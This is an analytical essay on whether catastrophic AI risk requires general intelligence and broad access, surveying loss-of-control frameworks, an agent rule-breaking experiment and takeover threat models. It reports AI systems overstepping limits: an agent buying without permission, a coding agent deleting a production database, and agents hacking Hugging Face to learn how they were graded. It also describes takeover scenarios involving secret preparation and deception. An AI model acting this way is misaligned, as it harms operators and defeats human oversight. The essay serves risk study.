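# When advanced AI could cause a catastrophe: how general its abilities must be and what resources it needs

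## The claim that danger requires general intelligence and broad resources

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer systems that do work that would otherwise take human thought, such as reading documents, writing software or predicting the shape of a protein. Some do a single job, while others, especially the large language models behind chatbots like ChatGPT, handle a very wide range of tasks. Companies now connect these models to email, payment services and machinery so that they can take actions as well as answer questions. Researchers and governments have asked whether such systems could cause a disaster on the scale of a pandemic or a war, and what conditions that would require.

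The strong form of a common claim is that an AI system is catastrophically dangerous only if it is generally intelligent and has broad access to resources such as money, computers, networks and machinery. This is appealing because a chess program cannot plan a coup however well it plays, and a brilliant adviser locked in a room can do little except talk. Regulators who believed the claim could leave specialised systems alone and concentrate on keeping general ones away from those resources.

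People use the claim to mean three different things. On the *necessity* reading, no AI system can cause a catastrophe unless it has both general intelligence and broad resources. A single convincing case with either one missing would refute this. One half of the claim could also fail without the other, for example if broad resources were necessary but general intelligence was not. On the *sufficiency* reading, any system that has both is dangerous. On the *likelihood* reading, a catastrophe is much more probable when both conditions are present than when one is absent, and no single case can refute that. Smoking, for example, raises the risk of lung cancer many times over, even though it is neither necessary nor sufficient for the disease. Strictly, the words "only if" commit a speaker to necessity alone, but people often treat arguments for the likelihood reading as arguments for necessity.

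Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, surveyed definitions of *loss of control*, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. They found no agreement on how intelligent the system has to be. Some writers place the danger at the point where AI surpasses people, and others refer explicitly to superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell refers only to a "sufficiently capable machine". Several official definitions, including the one in the International AI Safety Report, cover only "general-purpose" AI. Under that wording, a specialised system cannot cause loss of control no matter what it does, so the claim that the AI must have general abilities becomes true by definition. It is more useful to ask which systems could do the damage, whether or not it is called loss of control.

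### Capability and access

To illustrate the basic terms, suppose a firm uses an AI bookkeeper to read invoices, check them against orders and prepare payments. The firm could have a clerk approve every payment or let the system send the money itself.

*Capability* is what an AI system can do when it is well prompted and has the tools it needs. The two bookkeepers have the same capability. *Generality* is the breadth of that capability. A system that is good at accounts and weak or useless elsewhere is a *narrow system*. One that could also handle most other mental tasks that people can do, including unfamiliar ones, would have *general intelligence*, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI).

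*Resources* are what the system can draw on, such as the firm's bank balance, computing power, supplier records, passwords and the clerk's time. An *affordance* is a channel through which the system can affect the world, here the software link to the bank. A *permission* is what the firm authorises the system to do through that channel, such as paying known suppliers up to $5,000 without asking. *Access* means resources, affordances and permissions together. The *deployment context* is the task and the setting. The same bookkeeper with the same permissions poses a different risk in a bakery than in the treasury of a national electricity company.

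Affordances and permissions are easy to confuse, but a system can have one without the other. A bookkeeper that is allowed to pay but has no link to the bank cannot pay, whereas one with a live link but no authorisation can pay if enforcement fails. Stix and colleagues cite two incidents in which an AI system lacked permission to act but had the affordance, and acted. Operator, an OpenAI agent, bought something after its user had told it only to find the cheapest option, although OpenAI had trained it to ask before irreversible actions. A coding system deleted a company's production database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing.

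Capability and access are harder to separate than these definitions suggest. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the whole system with its built-in tools, because testing the model alone reveals little about how the product will perform. They acknowledge that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the software around it. If the bookkeeper is given a search engine and a programming environment, this way of measuring counts the change as a gain in capability as well as in affordances. The two conditions in the claim are therefore not independent, since a change in one can be measured as a change in the other.

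### Generality as a matter of degree

The word "general" suggests a line that a system either has or has not crossed. Researchers who try to measure generality mostly treat it as a scale. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper better known by the next words of its title, "Levels of AGI", proposed a grid with depth of performance on one side and breadth on the other. Above a level 0 for ordinary software, the depth levels compare a system with people:

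| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems placed there |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 |
| 4, Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | the game-playing systems Deep Blue and AlphaGo |
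| 5, Superhuman | better than every person | the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold |

"Levels of AGI" grades a general system by the minimum level it reaches across most non-physical tasks, so the system may perform far better on some of them. As of September 2023, the paper placed ChatGPT and its rivals at level 1 for general systems and left every higher general level empty. It associates most worries about human extinction with general systems at Virtuoso level and above, and predicts that harm below Expert AGI would come mainly from what people do with the systems. This is a forecast in a position paper, with no measurement behind it, but it fairly represents the view that catastrophe is more likely to come from highly capable general systems. The paper qualifies the forecast by noting that the order in which skills arrive matters. A system that learned a great deal of chemical engineering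 before it learned to reason about ethics might be dangerous well below the top level.

The grid has five steps above ordinary software for depth but only two values, narrow and general, for breadth. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such measures, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) criticize this in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. They grade generality in five steps, by how many kinds of task an agent masters. They grade it separately from autonomy, the complexity of the agent's goals, and efficacy, which is roughly its power to affect its surroundings. Waymo's self-driving car, one of the systems they profile, shows that breadth of ability differs from power to act, because it can only drive but moves a heavy vehicle through crowded streets with nobody at the wheel.

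*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, offers a newer, numerical measure of breadth. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Hendrycks, Song and colleagues give 10 points to each of the ten broad abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from a century of test results. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scores 27 out of 100. GPT-5, from 2025, scores 57, with 10 out of 10 for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 for reasoning about new problems, and 0 for storing new long-term memories. They warn against relying on the total, since a system could score 90 and still have a kind of amnesia because it lacked long-term memory. Burnell and colleagues publish no overall score and instead propose reporting a full profile that compares a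 system on each of ten mental faculties with a sample of adults who have at least a secondary education.

These totals are also flawed as a measure of danger because they give hearing, where the tests include keeping to a musical beat, as much weight as reasoning. A system that cannot keep a beat loses points but is no safer for it. Danger depends on whether a system's strengths cover the tasks that a particular route to disaster requires. Hendrycks and colleagues in effect concede this when they list kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including one able to engineer and produce a pandemic pathogen and one able to run sophisticated cyber campaigns against power grids. But they define these types without arguing that a system could be one of them without being AGI, so they deny more than refute the claim that danger requires general intelligence.

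Unevenness also makes it hard to tell what a system can do. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) starts from a pattern familiar to users, in which a model answers one question correctly and then gives a confident wrong answer to a similar one. Workarounds can also hide weaknesses. Developers make up for poor long-term memory by feeding a model enormous amounts of text at once, and for unreliable recall by giving it a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues regard such fixes as creating an illusion of generality, which is right if the aim is to measure the model's own cognitive abilities. For an assessment of harm, it doesn't matter whether a system remembers a supplier's account number or looks it up.

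### What counts as a catastrophe

Whether the two conditions are needed depends on how bad the outcome has to be, and the thresholds in use lie far apart. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, supplies a legal one. The text, which the legislation archive AGORA holds as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of three kinds of conduct:

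- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The Californian definition's threshold of fifty casualties is low compared with human extinction. In 1995 members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo passed it without AI when they released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023). A model that merely helped such a group would qualify under the definition, and it would need no money, laboratory or machinery of its own because the group would supply them. The act does, however, require generality. It covers only "frontier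 models", which must be designed for generality of output and exceed a set amount of training computation, so a narrow system falls outside it however many people it harms. This restriction is a decision about whom to regulate, and the legislature's own findings allow that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future.

Apollo Research's scale covers only loss of control and has three grades. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and could estimate the economic cost of 12. *Deviation* is limited, easily contained harm below about $1.4 billion. That threshold is adjusted for inflation from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more. *Bounded loss of control* means great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost, and includes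 8 of the 12 scenarios. *Strict loss of control* is permanent and total, as in human extinction, and includes the other 4. Stix and colleagues do not present the boundaries as exact. A more serious weakness is that they wanted to rate severity and persistence separately but used the same economic estimate for both, so their chart cannot show a disaster that is severe and brief. The middle grade is also very wide. Its upper end, which they illustrate with a figure of $550 trillion, is nearly 400,000 times its lower end.

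With payment rights at one ordinary firm, the bookkeeper can at worst empty that firm's accounts, which would be a deviation. If 100,000 firms ran the same system with the same flaw and each lost $12,000, the total would be $1.2 billion. That is above California's threshold, provided that the underlying model falls under the act and a court treats the losses as one incident, but still below Apollo's. The increase comes entirely from wider access, since the system is no more intelligent than before. But no quantity of payment rights would let a bookkeeper cause human extinction. For that it would need either much broader abilities or a connection to something far more destructive than a bank account. So the necessity reading looks weakest for harms just over the legal threshold and more plausible toward the extreme, and evidence about one end of the scale does not transfer to the other. Hendrycks,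 Mazeika and Woodside similarly distinguish catastrophes in general from existential ones, from which humanity could never recover. They count a permanent dystopia as existential, even though it need not involve any deaths.

### The three catalysts

An AI system that can do harm still needs something to turn that ability to a harmful end. Three such *catalysts* recur in the literature. In *misuse*, a person directs the system to do damage, as when a fraudster with a stolen password tells an AI bookkeeper to pay a fake supplier. With *misaligned goals*, the system pursues something its makers did not intend. A bookkeeper trained to reduce the number of unpaid invoices might pay all of them, including forgeries. A *malfunction* is a fault that involves no wrong goal. Users of OpenAI's early GPT models found that asking about a certain rare string of characters produced an explanation of the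 word "distribute". The same kind of fault in a payment system would be more serious. Apollo's researchers treat misuse as a route to the other two, whereas the Californian legislature's findings list malicious uses and malfunctions side by side. The difference matters little here, because all three catalysts rely on the same capability and access.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* adds competition between companies and between states as a source of risk. Unlike a catalyst, competition pushes people to deploy systems early and hand over more control to them, which increases what a catalyst could act on.

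The subject here is a system's power to do harm, not why the system would want to or why a person would want it to. Burnell and colleagues similarly distinguish a system's capabilities, what it can do, from its propensities, what it tends to do. Given this distinction, the sufficiency reading is false if it means that general intelligence and broad resources will by themselves produce a catastrophe, since a catalyst is also needed. It remains a serious claim if it means that a system with both could cause a catastrophe as soon as a catalyst occurred, a condition Apollo calls a "state of vulnerability".

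## How capability and access combine

Suppose the AI bookkeeper mistakes a forged invoice for a real one. The firm loses money only if the system can also prepare a valid payment, has a connection to the bank, and the authorisation rules either allow the payment or are not enforced. How much damage the loss does then depends on the setting.

An improvement in capability or access can be useless without the other. A far more capable AI bookkeeper with no link to the bank might still persuade a clerk to send money, but it would then be relying on the clerk's access. So it is hard to judge how dangerous a capability is without knowing what the system can reach, and through whom.

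### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research built a framework from the three steps that lie outside the system: deployment context, affordances and permissions. They would have preferred to start from capabilities, but found that researchers disagree about which ones an AI system needs to cause loss of control, what smaller skills make up each one, and how much of each would be enough. The thresholds that AI companies set for single capabilities also don't usually account for several working together. A firm can decide whether to give its AI bookkeeper a link to its bank without resolving these problems.

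Some affordances lead to others. If a system can open cloud-computing accounts and manage their passwords, it can give itself more computing power or a higher level of access. Stix and colleagues therefore advise deployers to consider every action an affordance would make possible, including actions unrelated to the task, and to withhold any affordance the task does not need. For permissions, they borrow the principle of *least privilege* from computer security, under which a person or program gets only the rights the job requires.

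Stix and colleagues call a deployment context high-stakes if a malfunction there would probably have severe effects, and if the surroundings are so complex and fast-moving that one failure is likely to set off others. Their examples are critical national infrastructure, the armed forces and AI research itself. Within the armed forces, a system that helps to aim weapons is in a high-stakes context, but one that only scans and transliterates old documents is not. In one scenario they reviewed, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports operate very slowly, and people recover only gradually after taking systems offline. Stix and colleagues would rule out a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

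The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), divides the problem in a similar way. They argue that severe loss of control requires sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that offers the opportunity. They assess the environment by its *criticality*, meaning the importance of what the AI system interacts with, and by the system's access and permissions. (They use "access" more narrowly, for resources and affordances.) A customer-service chatbot might run on the same model as a system that manages a cloud-computing platform, but only the system on the platform has the opportunity to create new computing resources or send a copy of the model elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues list seven candidate capabilities, including deception, persuasion and autonomous replication. They expect that an AI system would have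 to combine several of them, over long periods and outside the laboratory.

Charlotte Stix also belonged to the writing group of the international report, so the agreement between these two accounts is not independent confirmation. For harm to occur, Bengio and colleagues require a harmful propensity, whereas Stix and colleagues also allow for a pure malfunction. This difference matters for narrow systems. Software that balances an electricity grid can malfunction, but it would be odd to say it has a propensity to undermine human control.

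Both accounts count access a system could gain as well as access it already has. Apollo's *state of vulnerability* therefore begins as soon as an advanced AI system has, or could acquire without further human help, enough capability and access to cause loss of control. Stix and colleagues compare this state to a bomb waiting for a spark. People could create this state by installing a system in a critical setting with wide permissions, and economic pressure may push them to do so. The system could also create it by getting around its limits.

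Stix and colleagues argue that a world in this state would probably suffer loss of control eventually, because it would have to avoid every catalyst for as long as such systems were in service. Even perfectly aligned systems could malfunction. The way risk accumulates partly supports their argument. For example, a 1% chance of a catalyst each year becomes a 63% chance over a century if nothing else changes. But people can respond to early failures by withdrawing permissions or adding safeguards, and Stix and colleagues themselves recommend trying to hold off loss of control this way.

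The definition is also somewhat circular. It requires the system to have *enough* capability and access to cause loss of control, so it is hardly surprising that loss of control follows when a catalyst arrives. The definition doesn't specify how much is enough, which is what we want to know. The system must be advanced but need not be general, so a specialised system in charge of the right machinery could qualify.

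### An experiment that separates the conditions

Most of the literature on how these conditions combine consists of argument. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated 19 experimental studies of eight properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. They took the properties one at a time, and acknowledge that they did not model how the properties contribute jointly. A group at the Chinese technology company Tencent has since measured one such combination on a small scale. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, gave AI agents ordinary office and engineering tasks in a simulated environment and switched three conditions on or off independently:

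- Goal pressure: the task became urgent, for example because of an approaching deadline.
- Weakened constraints: partway through, a short summary replaced the agent's full record of the task. The summary kept the goal and the progress so far but left out what the operator had forbidden.
- Unsafe opportunity: the agent gained a tool that could carry out a forbidden action, although it could still finish acceptably without using it.

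Agents on long tasks often depend on summaries of this kind, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. During a run, the operator's rules stayed the same, and the only change was whether the agent could still see them. In one task, the operator asked for a plan to return a website's software to an earlier version after a failed update, and told the agent not to carry it out without approval. The model hy4-preview changed the live system when the summary omitted that instruction, but asked for approval when the summary included it.

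Ying and colleagues counted a run as loss of control if the agent took an unauthorised action that had an observable effect before anything prevented it. An agent that considered a forbidden action, or attempted one and met a block, did not count. They ran five models on six tasks, five times under each of the eight combinations of conditions, which makes 1,200 runs. With the two levels of goal pressure pooled, each figure below covers 300 of them:

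| | No unsafe action available | Unsafe action available |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints visible | 0% | 9.33% |
| Constraints omitted | 0% | 55% |

Goal pressure had a smaller effect. When the constraints were missing and an unsafe action was available, pressure raised the rate from 49.3% to 60.7%, though it slightly lowered the rate for one of the five models.

The researchers then tried ten new tasks under the most dangerous combination, with pressure on, constraints omitted and an unsafe action available. Agents took the unsafe action in 62% of 250 runs, ranging from 30% for hy4-preview to 92% for minimax-m2.7. When the researchers repeated all 250 runs with the constraints visible and everything else the same, the rate fell to 0%. On four of these tasks, the rate was also 0% with a summary that kept the constraints, compared with 87% with a summary that dropped them, so summarising was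 not itself the problem.

The two zeros in the first column of the table follow almost directly from the definition, since an agent with no unauthorised action available can hardly take one. The more informative result is the rise from 9.33% with the constraints visible to 55% with them missing. The paper's totals for each task imply that all 28 violations with visible constraints came from a single task, in which the agent had to recover a missing file and was supposed to report failure if the permitted methods ran out. On the other five tasks, agents that could see the rules and had the means to break them never did so in 250 runs. With the constraints missing, the rate ranged from 8% on one task to 100% on another, so a different choice of tasks could have produced a very different average. Ying and colleagues left the constraints out on purpose, so the experiment does not estimate how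 often real summarising software loses them.

All of this is far from catastrophe. The forbidden actions, which included deleting three emails, cancelling a meeting and suspending user accounts, happened only in a simulation. Even in real life, each would be a deviation on Apollo's scale. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI models, reserves the term "loss of control" for situations in which people cannot steer a system away from harm, and excludes single unsanctioned acts in controlled tests. By that standard, Ying and colleagues measured rule-breaking rather than loss of control. Simulated results also do not necessarily carry over to real use, a weakness that Uuk and colleagues found to some degree in all 19 studies they rated.

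The experiment is still useful as a small-scale model of how harm can depend on a combination of factors. The same models, made no more intelligent, went from perfect compliance on most tasks in one condition to frequent violations in another. The experiment also shows a weakness in permissions that exist only as instructions. If the bookkeeper's $5,000 limit is only a sentence in its memory, losing that sentence removes the limit. A bank that refuses larger payments enforces the limit regardless of what the bookkeeper remembers.

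### Limiting power instead of capability

If access matters this much, perhaps people could let capability grow and control access instead. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for this in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They think the word "intelligence" has confused the debate, so they distinguish capability from *power*, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". Modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors but have far more power because of better knowledge and tools.

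The fear is that growing capability will give AI systems more power, and that more power will lead to loss of control. People who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, tend to doubt that anyone can stop growing capability from bringing more power. They concentrate on alignment, so that a powerful system will not act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but think that people can stop AI systems from acquiring a catastrophic amount of power.

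Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. Engineers in other fields also have many ways to limit a system's power, such as granting it only the access it needs (least privilege), installing circuit breakers that halt a process when it crosses a safety threshold, and making actions reversible where possible. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, a system would have more difficulty persuading people to give it more access. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) restates their central idea that a long causal chain lies between capability and its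 effects on society, with the risks arising at deployment.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay leaves out military AI, which is a large omission for an argument about catastrophe. They concede that wide deployment could itself be dangerous, because an AI agent that controlled almost every consumer device might destroy data on a catastrophic scale. They see this mainly as a problem of concentrated power and recommend decentralisation.

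A sufficiently capable system might be able to widen its own access, as the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group agrees that controls on access are valuable while AI remains close to human ability, because they give people time to find something better. It thinks the same controls would be nearly useless against a much more capable system. Ordinary computer security assumes that attackers have limited resources and that defenders know which of their own tools and people they can trust, and a superintelligent adversary would violate both assumptions. The group also doubts that AI will be given access only after it has proven reliable. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions.

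The AI Futures Project also objects to abandoning the word "intelligence". It compares intelligence to size, which is hard to define across species too. A long thin snake is larger than a person by one measure and smaller by another, but everyone can agree that a jumbo jet is larger than a person. The group argues that a large enough gap in intelligence would likewise be real, even if nobody could rank Mozart against Einstein. I think the two sides are addressing different questions. Power is a better measure of what a system can do now, but intelligence still matters because it may determine how much power the system can gain later.

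How much access a system has depends partly on how capable it is, because a limit holds only against systems that cannot break it. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes a 2026 case in which hundreds of OpenAI agents, during an evaluation, got access to the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how the evaluation was grading them. In this case, the agents gained access through their own capabilities.

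One breach does not show that every limit will fail, and a bank's independent payment checks are harder to get around than a rule in a prompt. Much depends on whether people can strengthen the limits as fast as AI systems get better at breaking them. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that defenders can also use AI, and can examine the inside of the systems they are defending against. The AI Futures Project expects AI to begin improving itself within about a decade and to outpace such defences. Both positions rest on forecasts, so it is safer to judge a system by the access it could gain with its present abilities than by the access its owner intended. This also changes the original claim, because a system with enough general intelligence might not need broad resources at the start.

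### Minimal sufficient sets

In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), the philosopher J. L. Mackie offered a precise way to describe causes that work only in combination. His example was a house fire that investigators blame on a short circuit. A short circuit cannot burn down a house unless there is something flammable nearby and no sprinkler puts out the flames. A house fire can also start without a short circuit, for example from an overturned oil stove. But in this case the short circuit, the flammable material and the lack of a sprinkler were enough together, and the other two would not have been enough without the short circuit. Mackie called such a factor an *INUS condition*: an insufficient but necessary part of a set of conditions that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

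A *minimal sufficient set* is a group of conditions that are together enough for a catastrophe, but not enough if any one is missing. The same catastrophe may have many such sets, and a condition is necessary for it only if it belongs to all of them. The necessity reading of the original claim is that general intelligence and broad resources belong to every minimal sufficient set. The sufficiency reading is that those two conditions and a catalyst are together sufficient. The likelihood reading is that a set is more likely to be complete when general intelligence and broad resources are both present.

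More than one set of conditions could cause a national blackout that lasts for weeks and kills thousands of people. One set might consist of a narrow AI controller that balances the grid, direct authority over the switches, no operator who can intervene in time, and a software fault. Another might consist of a general AI agent that can plan and hack, an internet connection, poor security at the power company, and a harmful goal. General intelligence is necessary in the second set but plays no role in the first, and neither set includes broad resources.

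If the controller's set is realistic, general intelligence is an INUS condition for the blackout, not a necessary one. Whether the set is realistic depends on how engineers build grids, which is an empirical question. The answer may differ for other outcomes. Human extinction, for example, probably has far fewer sufficient sets than a blackout, and general intelligence might belong to all of them.

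The table below shows what would complete a sufficient set for four kinds of system, apart from a catalyst, which all of them need:

| | Little access | Broad access |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow system | People who act on its output and supply the missing skills, money and equipment | A setting in which its one skill controls something destructive, with no safeguard that works in time |
| General system | People who carry out its plans, or a way to gain access by persuasion, hacking or copying itself | Enough ability to overcome whatever defences remain |

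An AI system with general abilities and broad access to resources needs to acquire the least before it could cause a catastrophe, which is a good reason to think that generality and access make a catastrophe more likely. But a catastrophe doesn't require both, because it could also come from a general system with limited access, or from a narrow system with either broad or limited access.

The grid controller is hard to classify. It has access only to the grid, but hospitals need the grid to keep running. An assistant that can read a million people's calendars has much broader access and could probably do less damage. This is why Bengio and colleagues treat criticality as a separate factor. For some catastrophes, the original claim would be more accurate if it referred to access to something critical, which a system can have without broad resources.

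### How often the conditions coincide

Suppose a minimal sufficient set has five components, each independently present with probability 0.5. The probability that all five are present is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If people supply three of them, perhaps money, equipment and a network connection, the probability rises eightfold to 0.5², or 25%, without any change in the system's abilities. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the odds can change when people supply part of a set.

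The 3% applies to a single set. If ten such sets were independent and had no components in common, the probability that at least one was complete would be 1 − (1 − 0.03125)¹⁰, or about 27%. Someone may therefore be right that a particular route to disaster needs many unlikely conditions and still underestimate the total probability of disaster.

The five components are probably not independent. An advance in AI models tends to improve several abilities at once. Better planning, for example, helps with both hacking and persuasion. Stix and colleagues expect people to give more capable systems more access because they are more useful, and a capable system may also take access for itself. Suppose that in half of all possible futures each component has a 90% chance of being present, and in the other half each has a 10% chance. Each component's overall probability is still 50%, but all five occur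 together in about 30% of futures, compared with about 3% if they were independent.

Dependence can also reduce the danger. If a company cut off internet access whenever a system passed a hacking test, hacking ability and internet access would rarely occur together, even if each were common. Nobody knows which effect is stronger. The experiment by Ying and colleagues measures what happens when missing constraints and an unsafe opportunity coincide. Because the researchers set these conditions independently, it can't show how often they would coincide in a real company, where the same hurried deployment might cause both.

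## How much general ability an AI takeover would require

General intelligence is most plausibly necessary for a catastrophe when the AI system itself is the adversary. A *takeover* is a permanent loss of control that one or more AI systems bring about on purpose while people resist. By contrast, an AI bookkeeper that pays forged invoices does not try to stop the firm from finding the fault. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, draws the same contrast with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. He accepts that an AI system that doesn't seek power could do a lot of harm. But it could do only as much harm as its existing power allowed, and it wouldn't resist being stopped, so he finds it hard to see how the damage could grow to threaten humanity's whole future.

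### Why an adversary would need many skills

To take over, a system would have to hide its intentions, get money and computers, keep both out of the authorities' reach, and win or avoid a fight once people realised what was happening. These tasks have little in common, and being good at most of them might not be enough, because opponents can attack where the system is weak. A serious opponent who knows that a chess program plays endgames badly will trade off the pieces and win, even if the program plays openings brilliantly. People would also respond in ways that change the situation, such as disconnecting networks or going back to paper, so the system would have to handle problems unlike any in its training, which is part of what general intelligence means.

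In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described what winning would take. He called it a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI system to get one:

| Superpower | What it would provide |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | improvements to the system's own intelligence |
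| Strategizing | plans for distant goals and ways round opposition |
| Social manipulation | human support, and a way out of human control |
| Hacking | stolen money, computers and infrastructure |
| Technology research | military force, surveillance and space transport |
| Economic productivity | money to spend on the takeover |

Bostrom counted a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, so being the world's best hacker would not qualify. But he didn't think a system would have to start with all six superpowers, since one that was good enough at AI research might use that skill to build the others. In his scenario, researchers make an AI that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself. It takes over that work, becomes far more intelligent, prepares in secret while appearing friendly, and then acts openly. Such a system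 might start out fairly narrow, but it would be general by the time it faced an opponent.

Bostrom also thought that an agent with no opponents, if it were patient and careful about risks to its survival, could eventually take over much of the accessible universe with no more than human intelligence, or with great strength in only a few narrow areas. This suggests that an AI would need general abilities mainly to overcome opposition, because without resistance it would have plenty of time to make up for what it can't do.

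### Three conditions that fall short of AGI

Carlsmith describes the kind of system that he thinks people should worry about with three conditions:

- *Advanced capability*: it outperforms the best people at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or military, business and political strategy.
- *Agentic planning*: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
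- *Strategic awareness*: its model of the world is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

Strategic awareness is the condition that rules out most narrow systems. A strategically aware system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. To do that, it would need at least a working knowledge of companies, governments, computers and human motives. The Go-playing system AlphaGo makes plans, but it models only the board. Self-driving cars also plan, but Carlsmith doubts that their models are broad enough.

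The first condition refers only to *some* set of tasks, and Carlsmith says explicitly that a system could meet it without being AGI. A system with an ordinary understanding of the world and outstanding ability in a few fields could therefore satisfy all three conditions. Carlsmith deliberately chose a low threshold, knowing that it would include some systems too weak to be much of a threat, and he doubts that any level of capability is both necessary and sufficient for the risk.

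In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the philosophical arguments, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) agree that the case for worrying about takeover doesn't rely on a unified notion of general intelligence. It relies on AI being highly capable at tasks that are useful for gaining power, which they suggest calling "supercapability" rather than "superintelligence". They also discuss the opposing argument of the philosophers Müller and Cannon, who think that AI could threaten humanity only if it had a richer kind of general intelligence, including the ability to reflect on its own goals and change them. On this view, such a system would look for ethical coherence and so might abandon a monstrous goal. Bales and colleagues reply that some people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without abandoning their goals in this way. If people can combine general intelligence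 with dangerous goals, it is hard to see why AI systems couldn't.

Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, also thinks a takeover would take fewer skills than Bostrom's scenario suggests. He asks what would happen if an AGI had only the *crucial capabilities* for a takeover and was unimpressive at everything else. He concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, and expects there are others. How good the system must be at each depends on how well the world can defend itself. Sotala is still writing about a kind of AGI, so although he drops the requirement that it be superhuman at everything, he doesn't show that a narrow system could take over.

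He also points out that a system could do terrible damage without succeeding in a takeover. He uses the term *major strategic advantage* for a lead large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society. He defines a catastrophic risk as one of serious harm on a global scale, with ten million or more deaths. A system might attempt a takeover despite poor odds if it expected a rival to move first and leave it with worse odds. The attempt might fail because the system was weak in one skill, but it could still kill millions of people.

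### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argues that AI systems could defeat humanity without being more capable than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, he imagines a system that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training it takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained it could use the same computers to run an enormous number of copies. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers. Karnofsky compares them to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. Bales and colleagues call this advantage in numbers "supernumerosity" and note that it depends on the copies cooperating. Karnofsky assumes that they do, because he wants to know whether such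 an attack could succeed before asking why it would happen.

His argument lowers the level of skill required but not the range of skills. A system that can do any remote job is general by almost any definition, so the argument counts against the need for superintelligence but doesn't show that a narrow system could take over. Copying a system multiplies what it can already do, but a million copies would share the same weaknesses, such as being unable to keep a secret, and would lack the variety of strengths found among a million people.

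The number of copies comes from a short calculation in FLOP, the single arithmetical operations that AI chips perform. Karnofsky adapted two figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, which uses the human brain as a guide to how much computing a human-level AI would need:

- Training the system takes 10³⁰ FLOP.
- Running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so the computation used for training could run one copy for about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for one year. Karnofsky estimates that this many copies would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

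The number of copies that can run at once also depends on how long the training took. If it took a year, the same chips could run 300 million copies. If it took three months, there must have been four times as many chips, which could run 1.2 billion.

Karnofsky assumes that running the AI takes a tenth of the computing in the report's central estimate, and that training it takes about ten times the computing the report expected to be available in 2036. He chose figures that suit an early arrival, and thinks a later arrival would mean more copies. An AI that arrived later would have taken more computing to train, so its makers would have more computers to run it on.

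### The calculation with current figures

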